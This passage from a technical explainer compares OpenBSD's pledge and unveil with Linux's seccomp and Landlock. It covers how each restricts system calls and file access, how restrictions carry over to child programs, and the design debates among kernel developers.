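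The first call to `pledge` imposes some restrictions regardless of which promises the process makes. The process can no longer set the setuid bit on a file, so hijacked code cannot leave behind a program that runs with its owner's rights. The process also cannot make memory executable without the `prot_exec` promise. The kernel permits four harmless `ioctl` commands and allows others only with promises such as `audio`, `tty` and `video`, so programmers do not have to list the commands for each descriptor as they do under Capsicum.

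### What happens when a program breaks a promise

On OpenBSD, most `pledge` violations kill the process, whereas in capability mode a forbidden call returns an error and the program continues. The kernel sends the process `SIGABRT`, which it cannot catch in this case, and saves a copy of its memory in a core file if it can. Bob Beck, an OpenBSD developer, lists "No error returns" as a feature of `pledge` in his 2018 slides, *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD*.

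Killing the process has practical advantages over returning an error. A program that gets an error its author never expected may ignore it and continue in a bad state. Hijacked code can also use errors to find out which operations still work, whereas killing the process stops it at the first forbidden call. The core file then shows the programmer where that call happened. The disadvantage is that if the author forgets to promise an operation needed by a rarely used menu item, the program will crash when someone selects it, and users can lose their work.

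If a process includes `error` in its promises, a violation makes the call fail with `ENOSYS`, the usual error for a function that the system lacks, instead of killing the process.

A program can call `pledge` again at any time, but only to give up more promises. A request to regain a lost promise fails with `EPERM`, unless the process has the promise `error`, in which case the kernel ignores the request and reports success. This helps when a program starts under restrictions that its parent chose and then asks for more promises than the parent allowed. Without `error`, a program that checks for failure would probably exit at once.

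### Three processes with different promises

`pledge` works best when a programmer has already split a program into parts with different jobs. Beck's main example is `ntpd`, which corrects a computer's clock by asking time servers on the internet. OpenBSD runs it as three processes that communicate over pipes:

| Process | Job | Promises on Beck's slide |
|---|---|---|
| NTP | Exchanges messages with time servers | `stdio inet` |
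| DNS | Turns server names into addresses | `stdio dns` |
| Master | Sets the clock | `settime` |

The master also has to read from its pipes, which takes `stdio`, so the slide presumably shows only the promise that distinguishes it.

Suppose a malicious time server exploits a bug in the NTP process. The attacker's code cannot read any file, start a shell or set the clock. It can send false times to the master through the pipe, because the process normally sends times that way. It can also connect to any address on the internet, since `inet` does not restrict destinations, and could use the machine to scan other networks. Capsicum would block the call to `connect`, but using it would take the programmer more work.

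The DNS process can do much less. With `dns`, libc can read four configuration files, including `/etc/resolv.conf`, and open a special type of socket, `SOCK_DNS`. Libc uses these sockets only on port 53, the standard port for name lookups, so the kernel can distinguish lookups from other traffic. Only the master can set the clock, the one dangerous privilege, and it never communicates with the internet.

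`ntpd` also checks the time servers' answers against times it gets from web servers over HTTPS. To verify a web server's identity, it needs a list of trusted certificates, which it would normally read from a file. It loads the certificates into memory before calling `pledge`, so the process that makes the HTTPS connection needs no access to the file system.

### Opening first and promising less afterwards

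OpenBSD programs routinely acquire a resource, keep the descriptor or the data, and then drop the promise they needed to get it, as `ntpd` does with its certificates. RubyDoc.info's *pledge*, the documentation of a Ruby library for making the call, explains that `pledge` is meant for programs that need a wide range of operations while starting up and fewer once they begin to accept user input.

`ping` starts with root's rights because it needs them to open a raw socket. After opening it, `ping` returns to the rights of the user who ran it and then pledges `stdio inet dns`. Older Unix programs stopped after giving up root, which protected the system but left the user's own files exposed to bugs in the program.

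`nc`, a tool that makes and accepts many kinds of network connection, never has root privileges, so it cannot restrict itself by using `chroot` or switching to another account. Instead, as Beck describes, it starts with a broad set of promises and reduces it to what the user's command line requires. For an ordinary TCP connection, it ends with `stdio inet`.

The developers still make such changes to programs in the base system. OpenBSD (2026) logged one on 30 September 2026 for `rpki-client`, which downloads and checks signed records of the networks that may announce particular internet addresses, with the message "Now that we open early we can remove unix pledge". The `unix` promise lets a process create a local socket at any path, even without `wpath`, and connect to one at any path, even without `rpath`. Because `rpki-client` now opens what it needs earlier, it can work without the promise,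 and code that later hijacks it can no longer contact other services on the machine through their sockets. The commit came four minutes after the developers had moved the source tree on to work following version 8.0, so it should appear in the release after 8.0.

An ordinary FreeBSD program prepares for `cap_enter` in the same way. But Capsicum forces the programmer to finish collecting handles before the sandbox starts, while an OpenBSD programmer can stop halfway and keep a promise such as `rpath` for convenience.

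### Starting another program

A pledged process can run another program only if it has the `exec` promise. It usually also needs `proc`, to create the child process that will run the program. By default the new program starts without any pledge and, in the manual's words, "hopefully makes a new pledge soon".

Promises do not carry over to a new program by default because they record the needs of one program, as its author understood them. If Ana's mail reader starts her picture viewer to show an attachment, the mail reader's author cannot know what the viewer needs. If the promises carried over, the viewer would be killed at the first operation they did not allow. The *unveil* manual page gives this reasoning for file access, where new programs also start unrestricted. The call is meant to protect a program whose developer has designed its use carefully, and removing parts of the file system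 from arbitrary programs "is a dangerous concept". OpenBSD relies on programs to confine themselves, and its developers can add the calls to each program's source code because they maintain the whole base system.

The objection is that hijacked code will not choose to run a program whose own restrictions would stop the attack. A process with the promises `stdio proc exec` cannot itself open Ana's files or an internet connection, because it lacks `rpath` and `inet`. But it can run `cat` to read her SSH key and `nc` to send the key to a server abroad. The attack works even if both programs pledge only what they need. Once a promise string includes `exec`, the other promises do little to limit what an attacker can reach. Capsicum's flag, by contrast, stays set in every program that a sandboxed process starts, so Capsicum passes the fifth test by default.

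The objection does not apply to programs that use the second argument of `pledge`, called `execpromises`. This is another string of promises, which takes effect in whatever program the process runs next. If that program is setuid, the kernel refuses to start it and returns `EACCES`. Passing `NULL`, as Ana's viewer does, leaves the current setting unchanged.

The `execpromises` argument was added later. An early edition of OpenBSD's *pledge* manual page has a list of permitted file paths in its place, and RubyDoc.info dates `execpromises` to OpenBSD 6.3. In 2018 Beck described the argument as "not easy to use today" and thought it really needed to work together with `unveil`. He said the developers would know they had the design right when they could offer a useful `pledge` command that took a list of paths, a list of promises and any other command to run under them. His test case was `make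 build`, which compiles the whole operating system and runs many programs along the way.

Linux already had that ability. In *evolution of seccomp* (kees, 2015), kernel developer Kees Cook writes that one strength of seccomp, the Linux system call filter, is that a launcher such as `systemd` can set a filter for an unmodified program. This is called wrapping, and it matters most for software that the person running it did not write and cannot change. OpenBSD's default makes each program's own confinement more reliable but makes it harder to confine someone else's program.

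### Hiding the file system with unveil

Chromium's page-rendering process shows why promises alone were not enough. Beck's slides list its promises on OpenBSD as `stdio rpath flock prot_exec recvfd sendfd ps`. The process handles pages from any website and needs `rpath` to read some files, but `rpath` lets it read all of Ana's files. Beck noted that it "could still go after my ssh keys". The browser cannot use `chroot` to prevent this because it is not setuid.

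`unveil` takes a path and a string of permission letters. Suppose Ana's viewer is to browse a whole folder of pictures and keep small previews in a cache:

```c
unveil("/home/ana/Pictures", "r");
unveil("/home/ana/.cache/viewer", "rwc");
pledge("stdio rpath wpath cpath", NULL);
```

The first call hides the whole file system from the viewer except the pictures, and the second makes the cache visible too. Opening `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` then fails with `ENOENT`, the error for a file that does not exist. Overwriting a picture fails with `EACCES`, because the path is visible but the call did not grant write permission.

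| Letter | Permits on the path | Matching promises |
|---|---|---|
| `r` | Reading | `rpath` |
| `w` | Writing, changing attributes, connecting to local sockets | `wpath`, `fattr`, `chown` |
| `x` | Running as a program | `exec` |
| `c` | Creating and removing | `cpath`, `dpath`, `unix` |

An operation has to satisfy both `pledge` and `unveil`. If the viewer has the `rpath` promise but the file's path was unveiled without `r`, it cannot read the file. If the path has `r` but the viewer lacks `rpath`, the kernel kills the viewer when it tries to read the file. A programmer can therefore use promises to limit which operations the program performs and unveiled paths to limit where it performs them.

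The rule for a directory covers everything below it, except where a more specific rule applies. A program can therefore unveil Ana's home directory for reading and then call `unveil` on `.ssh` with an empty permission string to block access to that folder. The kernel tracks a directory as an object, so if someone deletes the directory and creates another with the same name, the program cannot access the new one. It tracks an ordinary file by its name within the directory that contains it. Many programs save a file by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one, and the new copy stays visible because it has the same name. Programmers easily get these details wrong, so the manual advises unveiling the directories that hold a program's files in many cases, instead of the individual files.

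#### Locking the list

The list offers no protection against hijacked code until the program locks it, because `unveil` can still reach every path in the file system. *What is Unveil*, a slide by OpenBSD's developers, notes that later calls can open up more of the file system. A program can lock the list by calling `unveil(NULL, NULL)` or, as Ana's viewer does in its last line, by calling `pledge` without the `unveil` promise. After that, any further `unveil` call fails with `EPERM`, so the restriction passes the fourth test because the process cannot undo it.

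Many programs in the base system need only one or two `unveil` calls, often placed directly before `pledge`. *The Evolution of unveil*, another of the developers' slides, shows `acme-client`, which obtains certificates for web servers. The process that saves certificates unveils the certificate directory with `rwc`, and the process that talks to the network unveils only the file listing its trusted authorities, with `r`. The same slide recommends `unveil` for programs that are hard to pledge, because a program may need many kinds of operation but use few files.

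#### Descriptors already open

Files that a process opened before calling `unveil` stay usable. According to the manual, the first `unveil` call removes the file system from the view of calls such as `open`, `chmod` and `rename`, which take a path. Beck places the checks in the kernel's name lookup code, which `read` and `write` don't use because they take a descriptor. `cap_enter` also leaves open files usable, so with either call, programmers close any descriptors that the risky code should not have.

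Likewise, a process can use an open file that it receives from another process, even if the file is outside its unveiled paths. Chromium's main process can supply its confined processes with single files this way, and OpenBSD therefore does reasonably well on the third test, whether handles can be passed on. However, the kernel does not allow processes to pass descriptors for directories, because the receiver could use one as a starting point for opening files by name. An OpenBSD program can thus give a helper files one at a time, but not a whole branch of the file system, which Watson and colleagues proposed giving to Apache's worker processes.

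#### What unveil does not solve

According to Beck's slides, the kernel saves a reference to each unveiled directory, which makes an unveiled directory resemble a Capsicum directory descriptor. But the process has no handle to that directory. It still names files by path, and the kernel still decides whether to allow each access, though it permits fewer paths. `unveil` therefore reduces ambient authority, but the confused deputy problem remains for the files the process can still reach. In the case of Hardy's compiler, the programmer would have to unveil SYSX for writing, so a user could still make the compiler overwrite the billing records. Hiding BILL with its own rule would bring back the list of exceptions that Hardy had found inadequate.

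isopenbsdsecu.re's *Unveil*, part of an independent website that assesses OpenBSD's defences, calls unveil "a really nice mitigation" because it keeps compromised software away from encryption keys and other private files. It also praises unveil for returning an error instead of killing the process, since a program can handle a missing file gracefully. The manual, however, warns that programs "misbehave badly when their files unexpectedly disappear". Both can be true, because most programs cope with a missing document but few cope with a missing library or configuration file that has always been there.

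As with `pledge`, a program started with `execve` begins without any unveiled paths and sees the whole file system, according to the manual. But *UNVEILRO(1)* documents a tool that runs an unmodified command with a read-only view of the file system, apart from writing to devices and creating files in `/tmp`. This could not work if the kernel always discarded the list of unveiled paths on `execve`. Most likely, the list survives when the launching process has also set `execpromises`, which would fit Beck's wish to combine the two. According to the tool's documentation, running it as root is not supported, and using it on programs that already call `pledge` or `unveil` is not recommended.

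### What changed in 2026

OpenBSD 7.9, released on 19 May 2026, removed the `tmppath` promise, which had let programs create temporary files in `/tmp` without `wpath` or `cpath`. Although it was presented as a rule about operations, `tmppath` was really a rule about a place, which `unveil` can express directly. In its release notes, OpenBSD (2026) tells programmers to unveil `/tmp` with `rwc` and pledge `rpath wpath cpath` instead, which it considers safer. Programs that still request `tmppath` now get the error `EINVAL`. In March, bluhm (2026) had announced in *OpenBSD Errata* kernel patches for versions 7.7 and 7.8 that corrected flaws in `tmppath` and `unveil`, and warned that some add-on packages might need updating first.

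Version 7.9 also changed how pledged programs read certain system files. Some library functions need files that the program itself has no reason to open, such as `/etc/localtime` for the time zone and `/etc/resolv.conf` for name lookups. The kernel used to make an exception for these paths, so any code in the process, including an attacker's, could open them. The new system call `__pledge_open` is for libc alone, and it works even when the program has no `rpath` or `unveil` hides the file. The descriptor it returns is read-only, and the process cannot use it to change the file's permissions or pass it to another process. These limits resemble Capsicum's descriptor rights, but programs cannot set them for their own files.

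OpenBSD (2026) dates version 8.0 to 20 October 2026. Linuxiac's *OpenBSD 8.0 Released with 64-vCPU VM Support, Intel Arc Graphics* reports improvements to `pledge` and `unveil` in this version but gives no details. *OpenBSD 8.0 Released* (rueda, 2026) reports that the privileged and unprivileged parts of `syslogd`, which collects the system's log messages, are now separate program files. Code that hijacks the unprivileged part will no longer have the privileged part's instructions in its own memory.

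### Named groups against fine filters

Beck's slides present `pledge` as easy to learn and to add to a program because it offers "realistic subsets" of ordinary Unix functions. Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's founder, had argued for it more sharply in 2015 slides that compared it with seccomp. He described a seccomp filter as a Turing-complete program that monitors another program, and asked who monitors the filter. He argued that the filter is stored separately from the program, easily gets out of sync when someone updates either one, and has no real information about what the program is doing.

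Cook replied that seccomp filters always halt, so they are not Turing complete, and that the kernel still monitors programs and verifies each filter before using it. Programs that use seccomp define the filter in their own code, just as they would write a call to `pledge`. A filter can stop matching its program only when someone other than the program's developers writes it for an unmodified program, and he regards the option to do so as an advantage. He saw no difference between the two systems in knowing what a program is doing, since both filter system calls. He added that a library could sort the Linux system calls into named groups to provide `pledge` on top of seccomp "very easily".

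Cook is right about how seccomp works, but the better argument for OpenBSD came from the comments below his post. A commenter signing as djm, the login of an OpenBSD developer, wrote that the mechanism matters less than an implied contract between libc and the promises. If a Linux program's filter permits `open` but not `openat`, an update that makes the C library's file functions use `openat` will break the program, even though its code and filter haven't changed. On OpenBSD, a program that has promised `rpath` would keep working after the same change, because whoever changed the library would have to preserve the promise's meaning. djm thought this was easier to arrange where one project develops the kernel and libc together. Cook agreed, and called the mapping from names to system calls "the real trick". The changes in version 7.9 support djm's point, since `__pledge_open` required matching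 work in the kernel and libc, and removing `tmppath` meant finding every program that used it.

Because `pledge` grants system calls in named groups, it is less precise than seccomp. A decoder that only reads, writes and exits needs three system calls, and seccomp can limit it to those. With `pledge` it gets the 71 in `stdio`, and an attacker who controls the decoder could exploit a bug in the kernel's code for any of them. Cook wanted to reduce the amount of kernel code exposed to programs, and he criticized `pledge` for being less granular. But he also observed that few Linux programs used seccomp at the time, naming Chrome and the file server `vsftpd` as two that did, and conceded that seccomp's granularity was arguably the reason.

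Cook envied two features of OpenBSD's design. The first was `SOCK_DNS`, which had no Linux equivalent, so a filter could hardly distinguish sockets by their purpose. The second was the list of permitted paths that `pledge` then had, the forerunner of `unveil`. A seccomp filter cannot read a path at all. Cook noted that most of the arguments hidden from seccomp do reach the layer of the Linux kernel that serves its security modules. The year before, he had experimented with matching paths there, so that programs could declare their own lists of permitted files.

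## Landlock in Linux: restricting access to files

Landlock lets any Linux program restrict which files it and its children can use, without special privileges. Linux has included it since version 5.13, released in 2021. As with OpenBSD's `unveil`, a program lists directories and what it needs to do under each one, and the kernel refuses other uses. The restrictions also apply to programs that the process starts later, so a launcher can confine unmodified software. Unlike `unveil`, Landlock cannot make a directory read-only inside a writable one.

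Mickaël Salaün began Landlock in 2016 as an extension of seccomp. He soon found the system call layer poorly suited to checks that depend on what a file or process is, as he recounts in *Landlock* (2024). He moved the checks to the Linux Security Modules framework, a set of points inside the kernel where modules such as SELinux can refuse an operation. For several years, programs had to express their rules as eBPF code, small programs that the kernel loads and runs. Salaün dropped eBPF in 2020 because attackers could use it against the kernel, and because the kernel could combine several such programs only by running them one after another. *Landlock (finally) sets sail* (Corbet, 2021) counts 34 versions over more than five years.

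The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'landlock_v34'*, the message that accompanied the finished code, lists Capsicum, `pledge` and `unveil` among Landlock's inspirations. *Landlock*, the kernel's guide for programmers (Salaün, 2026), gives the goal as restricting "ambient rights" such as access to the whole file system. Landlock can only refuse requests, so the ordinary Unix permissions and any SELinux policy still apply. Salaün argues against relying on an administrator's policy alone because it has to cover every possible run of a program and so ends up too broad. A picture viewer can set a much narrower policy for itself because the user has told it which picture to open.

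### Three system calls

Suppose Ana uses a build tool that should be able to read her home directory but change only `/home/ana/project`. The tool creates a ruleset, adds rules to it and then enforces it. Without error checks, the code is:

```c
#define READ  (LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_READ_FILE | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_READ_DIR)
#define WRITE (LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_WRITE_FILE | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_TRUNCATE | \
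               LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_REG | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_REMOVE_FILE)

struct landlock_ruleset_attr attr = { .handled_access_fs = READ | WRITE };
int rs = landlock_create_ruleset(&attr, sizeof(attr), 0);

struct landlock_path_beneath_attr home = {
    .allowed_access = READ,
    .parent_fd = open("/home/ana", O_PATH | O_CLOEXEC),
};
landlock_add_rule(rs, LANDLOCK_RULE_PATH_BENEATH, &home, 0);

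struct landlock_path_beneath_attr project = {
    .allowed_access = READ | WRITE,
    .parent_fd = open("/home/ana/project", O_PATH | O_CLOEXEC),
};
landlock_add_rule(rs, LANDLOCK_RULE_PATH_BENEATH, &project, 0);

prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0);
landlock_restrict_self(rs, 0);
```

`landlock_create_ruleset` declares which rights the ruleset handles, meaning which operations the kernel will refuse unless a rule allows them. It returns a file descriptor for the new, empty ruleset. Each call to `landlock_add_rule` allows some of those rights at and below one directory. The program identifies the directory by an open descriptor instead of a path, and can use the `O_PATH` flag to get that descriptor without opening the directory's contents. A real build tool would need another rule for reading `/usr`, where the compiler and its libraries are. `landlock_restrict_self` enforces the ruleset.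 The process cannot remove it afterwards, so Landlock passes the fourth of the five tests.

### Why a program must list the rights it handles

Landlock had 13 file rights in Linux 5.13 and 17 by October 2026. Each ruleset lists the rights it handles, and the kernel continues to permit operations that the list omits. If the kernel instead refused everything a ruleset did not allow, each new right could break existing programs. For example, truncation, which cuts a file short, became a Landlock right only in the third ABI version (Linux numbers Landlock's feature sets this way). A program written earlier could not have asked for permission to truncate files, so its log rotation might fail on a newer kernel.

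Omitting rights from a ruleset can be dangerous. The code above does not handle the rights to create directories or symbolic links, so the build tool can still create both anywhere that Ana can. Programmers therefore normally list every right they know of and have tested. An older kernel rejects a ruleset containing a right it does not support, so a portable program first checks the kernel's ABI version and removes any unsupported rights.

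OpenBSD has less need of this contract because one project maintains both its kernel and its C library. Linux distributions combine kernels and programs of different ages. Salaün gives this as the reason Landlock's calls take numeric flags and structures, while `pledge` takes a string. A compiler can also catch a misspelt flag, but not a misspelt word inside a string.

### Why Landlock requires no_new_privs

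The `prctl` line sets `no_new_privs`, an attribute that stops a process from gaining rights when it runs another program. Without it, a setuid program owned by root would run with root's rights but under restrictions an ordinary user had chosen. An attacker could then decide which files the program could open. If the program handled a missing configuration file badly, for example, the attacker could trigger that fault and turn the program into a confused deputy.

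With `no_new_privs` set, a setuid program starts with only the caller's rights, much as it does in Capsicum's capability mode, so commands that need to gain root's rights, such as `sudo`, stop working inside the sandbox.

`landlock_restrict_self` fails unless the calling process has set the `no_new_privs` attribute or has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, the broadest Linux capability. Salaün calls it risky to rely on the capability and enforce a ruleset without the attribute. If a process sets the attribute with a separate `prctl` call and enforcement then fails, the process can no longer run setuid programs normally but is not in a sandbox. Since ABI version 11, a process can instead pass `landlock_restrict_self` a flag that sets the attribute only if enforcement succeeds.

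### How the kernel decides

Each ruleset that a process enforces becomes a layer, and all the layers that apply to the process form its domain. Write H for the rights that a layer handles, and (d, A) for a rule that allows the set of rights A at and below directory d. When a process requests right r on file f, the kernel applies this test:

```
path(f) = f and every directory above it, up to the root

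A layer grants r on f if
    r is not in H, or
    the layer has a rule (d, A) with d in path(f) and r in A.

The domain grants r on f if every layer grants r on f.
```

The rules within a layer combine to grant access, but every layer must allow a request. If a program requests several rights at once, as when it opens a file for reading and writing, every layer must allow each right. The kernel's other access controls must also allow the request.

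To apply the test, the kernel starts at the requested file and walks up towards the root. At each step it marks the layers whose rules for that file or directory grant the request. It can stop as soon as every layer has granted access. If any layer still hasn't done so after the kernel checks the root, the request fails with `EACCES`, the usual permission error.

The build tool has one layer with two rules, which give these results:

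| Request | Rules on the path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write `/home/ana/project/src/main.c` | `project`: read and write; home: read | Allowed |
| Write `/home/ana/.bashrc` | Home: read | Refused |
| Read `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` | Home: read | Allowed |
| Read `/etc/passwd` | None | Refused |

The third result follows from making the whole home directory readable. Hijacked code in the build tool could not alter Ana's SSH key, but it could read the key and, if it had network access, send it elsewhere. Salaün recommends granting rights on the lowest directories that meet the program's needs, such as `~/doc` for reading and `~/tmp` for reading and writing, instead of making all of `~` readable.

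### Why a rule cannot take a right away

Suppose the project contains a `.git` directory, where the version control program git stores the project's history and scripts called hooks. If Ana uses git outside the sandbox, it runs these hooks automatically with her full authority. A careful programmer might therefore try to make `.git` read-only by adding a third rule that allows only reading there.

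The third rule, on `.git`, has no effect. When the tool writes to `.git/hooks/pre-commit`, the kernel walks up the directory tree and finds the rule for `.git`, which does not allow writing. It then continues to `project`, whose rule does allow writing, and grants the request. Adding a rule to a layer can allow more access but never less. The third rule would have worked under OpenBSD's `unveil`, where the most specific path decides.

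A second layer does not solve the problem of keeping `.git` read-only while the tool writes elsewhere in `project`. If that layer handles writing and has only a read rule for `.git`, the kernel refuses writes everywhere, because the new layer allows none. The programmer would have to grant writing separately on `src`, `tests` and every other sibling of `.git`. The tool could then not write in a new top-level folder or create files at the top of the project without a right on `project`, which would also cover `.git`.

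#### The argument over the additive rule

Before the merge, Landlock's developers disagreed about whether a rule on a directory should restrict access that a broader rule in the same layer grants. Change notes from November 2020 already included a proposal to exclude such exceptions (Openwall, 2020). When Jann Horn tested version 26 two months later, however, a read-only rule on `/tmp` still blocked writing there, even though another rule made the whole file system writable. Salaün thought users would expect this result, but Horn (2021) replied on the kernel mailing list that he would expect the write to succeed.

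Horn's example was a program that loads libraries from `/usr/lib` and writes its output to a directory chosen by the user. It has a read rule for the first and a write rule for the second. If the most specific rule decided and the user chose an output directory inside `/usr/lib`, the write rule would hide the read rule, and the program could no longer load libraries from that directory. To avoid this, every command-line tool would have to check whether its directories overlapped. Horn proposed leaving exceptions for later and giving them their own flag.

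Linux adopted the additive behaviour, and users soon needed exceptions again. In *R/O protection for lower level dirs*, an April 2024 mailing-list thread, a user described building software packages for the ALT Linux distribution. The build puts finished files in a directory inside the temporary folder, and test scripts that need to write to that folder sometimes damage them. The user wanted the inner directory to be read-only. Salaün (2024) confirmed that rules in one ruleset add up wherever their directories are. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI has a similar need because it protects some subdirectories of a writable project.

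Horn's design suits programs that receive their paths from users, but the later requests show that Salaün was also right about what users expect. Suess (2025), in *[PATCH 0/3] Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT*, proposed a flag that, when set on a directory's rule, would make the kernel ignore rights granted further up the tree. Ana's home directory could then be writable while `.bashrc` and `.ssh` stayed protected.

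A flag that only stopped the upward walk would not solve a problem that Horn pointed out in 2021. Hijacked code could rename `.ssh` to `old_ssh`. When the program next started and built its ruleset, it would protect the wrong path and leave the renamed folder open. In the eighth version, Suess (2026) therefore also forbids renaming, moving or removing the protected directory or any directory above it. The ninth version, from 21 June 2026, documents these protections more fully. The flag is still a proposal, and in Salaün's October 2026 guide the only flag that `landlock_add_rule` accepts controls logging.

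### Moving and linking files

When a program adds a rule, the kernel looks up the inode behind the directory descriptor. An inode is the kernel's record of a file or directory, independent of its name. The kernel ties the rule to the inode in memory and discards the rule when no ruleset or domain needs it. Salaün could not store labels on the files themselves, as SELinux does, because many sandboxes may have different policies for the same file, and some files are read-only or belong to someone else. Absolute paths would not work either, because Linux processes can have different views of the directory tree.

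Landlock attaches each rule to an inode, so a rule on a directory still applies if someone renames the directory. This also means that a program can add a rule only for something that already exists. If an editor replaces a file with a new copy, a rule on that file stops applying because the copy has a new inode. `unveil` avoids this problem by tracking files by name.

Because the kernel finds rules by walking up from a file, moving a file can change which rules apply to it. The build tool might try this:

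```
ln /home/ana/.bashrc /home/ana/project/notes
```

The command tries to create a hard link, a second name for the same file. If the kernel allowed it, the tool could alter `.bashrc` by writing to `project/notes`, which the project's rule permits. A later shell would then run any commands the tool had added.

Landlock first prevented this by refusing every link or rename between directories. The second ABI version introduced the right `LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_REFER`, which allows such operations under these conditions:

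- The rules must grant `REFER` on both the source and the destination directory.
- The file must not gain any right at its new location.
- The destination must allow the creation of that type of file, and for a rename the source must allow its removal.

The `ln` command fails the second condition because `.bashrc` is read-only where it is now and would become writable in the project. Moving a file from `project/src` to `project/lib` is allowed if the project's rule includes `REFER`, because the file has the same rights in both places. With several layers, the kernel has to compare the rights in each one. Salaün describes this as the most complex part of Landlock.

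The kernel normally permits whatever a ruleset does not handle, but `REFER` is an exception. Every file ruleset denies moving or linking a file into a different directory unless a rule allows it, even if the programmer never mentioned the right. Without this exception, a sandbox written for the first ABI version would have become easier to escape on a newer kernel.

If a process lacks the `REFER` right for a move, or the move would give it more rights over the file, the move fails with `EXDEV`, the error Linux already used for moves between file systems. Commands such as `mv` respond by copying the file and deleting the original, so ordinary programs often continue to work, though more slowly. The copy is a new file whose rights come only from its new location. If the process may not create or remove the files, the error is `EACCES`, which indicates that copying will not help.

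The no-gain check has had at least one flaw. In complicated arrangements of mounted file systems, a directory could end up outside the mount through which a process had reached it. The kernel then failed to apply some of the relevant rules, so the process could widen its rights by renaming or linking. Salaün's guide lists the fix among Landlock's errata. A process with file restrictions also cannot mount file systems at all, because mounting rearranges the directory tree. It can still call `chroot` if it has the necessary privilege, because `chroot` only narrows the part of the tree visible to the process.

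### Layers, children and other processes

Calling `landlock_restrict_self` again adds a layer. Salaün's 2024 paper illustrates this with an image viewer running under three layers:

| Layer | Who adds it | Access to Ana's files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The session manager, when she logs in | Read and write her home directory |
| 2 | A sandbox launcher | Read her pictures; read and write the viewer's cache and settings |
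| 3 | The viewer itself | Read one picture; read and write the cache |

The viewer can open the picture only if all three layers allow it. If a malicious picture hijacks the viewer and leaves a second exploit in the cache, that exploit could take over the viewer at its next launch, before the viewer creates its own layer. The outer two layers would still prevent the exploit from reading Ana's SSH key.

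Whoever writes one layer does not need to know what the others allow. A new child process starts in its parent's domain and stays there when it runs a different program. Landlock therefore passes the fifth test and supports wrapping. The kernel source includes a sample launcher, `sandboxer`, which reads lists of directories from environment variables, enforces them and then runs any command. Horn used it to run the ordinary `dd` program in his experiment. Someone who wraps a program this way has to find out which files it needs. The same difficulty kept OpenBSD's developers from letting unveiled paths carry over by default.

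A new layer does not apply to children that the process created earlier or, by default, to its other threads. Because threads share memory, hijacked code could use an unrestricted thread to escape. A program should enforce its ruleset before it creates threads or, with ABI version 8 or later, pass a flag that applies the ruleset to all of them at once.

The kernel permits at most 16 layers, after which `landlock_restrict_self` fails with `E2BIG`. A program started through several launchers that each add a layer can hit this limit even if its own ruleset is correct. Salaün advises programs to build one careful ruleset instead of adding layers repeatedly. The limit allows a compact representation in which the kernel merges all layers into one set of rules. With seccomp, the kernel has to run each stacked filter in turn, so every added filter makes the check slower.

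Restricting files would achieve little if hijacked code could control a process outside the sandbox. Debuggers use the `ptrace` call to read and alter another process's memory, and hijacked code in the build tool might use it to make Ana's shell edit `.bashrc`. Landlock therefore restricts `ptrace` automatically. A confined process can trace only processes in its own domain or in domains nested inside it. The same restriction covers sensitive files under `/proc` that expose a process's memory and open descriptors. Signals and sockets need separate rules.

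### Open descriptors

As with Capsicum and `unveil`, files that a process opened before it confined itself stay usable, so programmers have to close any that the confined code should not have. Terminal descriptors are easy to forget. On older Linux systems, a process with one could insert characters into the terminal's input as if the user had typed them, so a command running under Landlock could have typed commands into Ana's unrestricted shell. Modern kernels normally require `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` for this, although administrators can change the setting. For older systems, Salaün recommends closing inherited terminal descriptors, or reopening them without the right to send commands to devices.

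Unlike in Capsicum, holding a directory descriptor under Landlock doesn't give a process permission to open the files below it. The kernel checks each `openat` call against the caller's domain, the set of rules attached to that process. A build tool that opened Ana's `Documents` directory for listing before the restrictions applied could still list it, but would need a rule to open a letter inside. Because a Landlock process still opens new files by name, Landlock is closer to `unveil` than to Capsicum on the first test, access only through handles.

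Descriptors for individual files keep some restrictions. When a confined process opens a file, the kernel checks the read and write rights and sets the descriptor's mode accordingly. It also records whether the rules allow truncation and, for a device, `ioctl` commands. According to *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026), calling `truncate` on a path should have the same result as opening the file and calling `ftruncate` on the descriptor. If the rules permit writing but not truncation, both calls fail.

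These recorded rights stay with the open file when a process passes it to another, even if the receiver has no Landlock restrictions. Suppose the build tool may write to a log but not truncate it, and it sends the log's descriptor to an unrestricted helper. The helper cannot truncate the log through that descriptor either. If the kernel applied only the helper's rights, the helper might send back a more powerful descriptor than it received, which would make it a confused deputy.

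A helper outside the sandbox can open a file and pass it in, and the confined process can use it with the helper's rights. Landlock therefore meets the third test for individual files. It does poorly on the second because a descriptor's rights come from the rules in force when the file is opened. A process can add a layer of rules and reopen a file, but Landlock has no equivalent of `cap_rights_limit` for removing a right from a descriptor the process already holds.

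### What Landlock does not restrict

Landlock still cannot restrict several file operations. Salaün's guide lists `chdir`, `stat`, `flock`, `chmod`, `chown`, `setxattr`, `utime`, `fcntl`, `access` and related calls. A confined process can perform them wherever ordinary Unix permissions and other security modules allow.

Hijacked code in a process that has no rule for Ana's home directory could therefore call `stat` on `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` and learn that the file exists, how large it is and when it last changed. With `unveil`, the file would appear to be missing. Under Landlock, the code could also call `chmod` and make the key readable by every account on the machine. It still could not open the file to read the key, but another user might. Capsicum and `pledge` can both prevent this.

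A reader commenting on Corbet's article quoted the 2021 list of operations Landlock could not restrict. Salaün replied that he was adding controls in stages because security code needs extensive tests and review. The list also included `truncate` and `ioctl`. The lack of control over `truncate` was serious because a process without permission to write to a file could still empty it. Landlock can now restrict truncation and the use of `ioctl` on devices.

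Programs can fill some of the gaps with seccomp. A picture viewer has no reason to change permissions, so a filter can block `chmod` and its variants. But the build tool may need `chmod` to mark its finished programs as executable, and a filter cannot allow the call inside `project` and refuse it for `.ssh` because it cannot read paths.

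## Landlock beyond files: network, processes and kernel privileges

File rules keep Ana's build tool from changing anything outside her project, but they do not stop it from sending her files to a server or asking another program to act for it. Since Linux 6.7, Landlock's developers have added controls for network ports, signals, local sockets and the privileges a process can obtain inside the kernel. Several of these are less than a year old, so a Landlock sandbox's protection depends heavily on the kernel version.

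### Twelve versions

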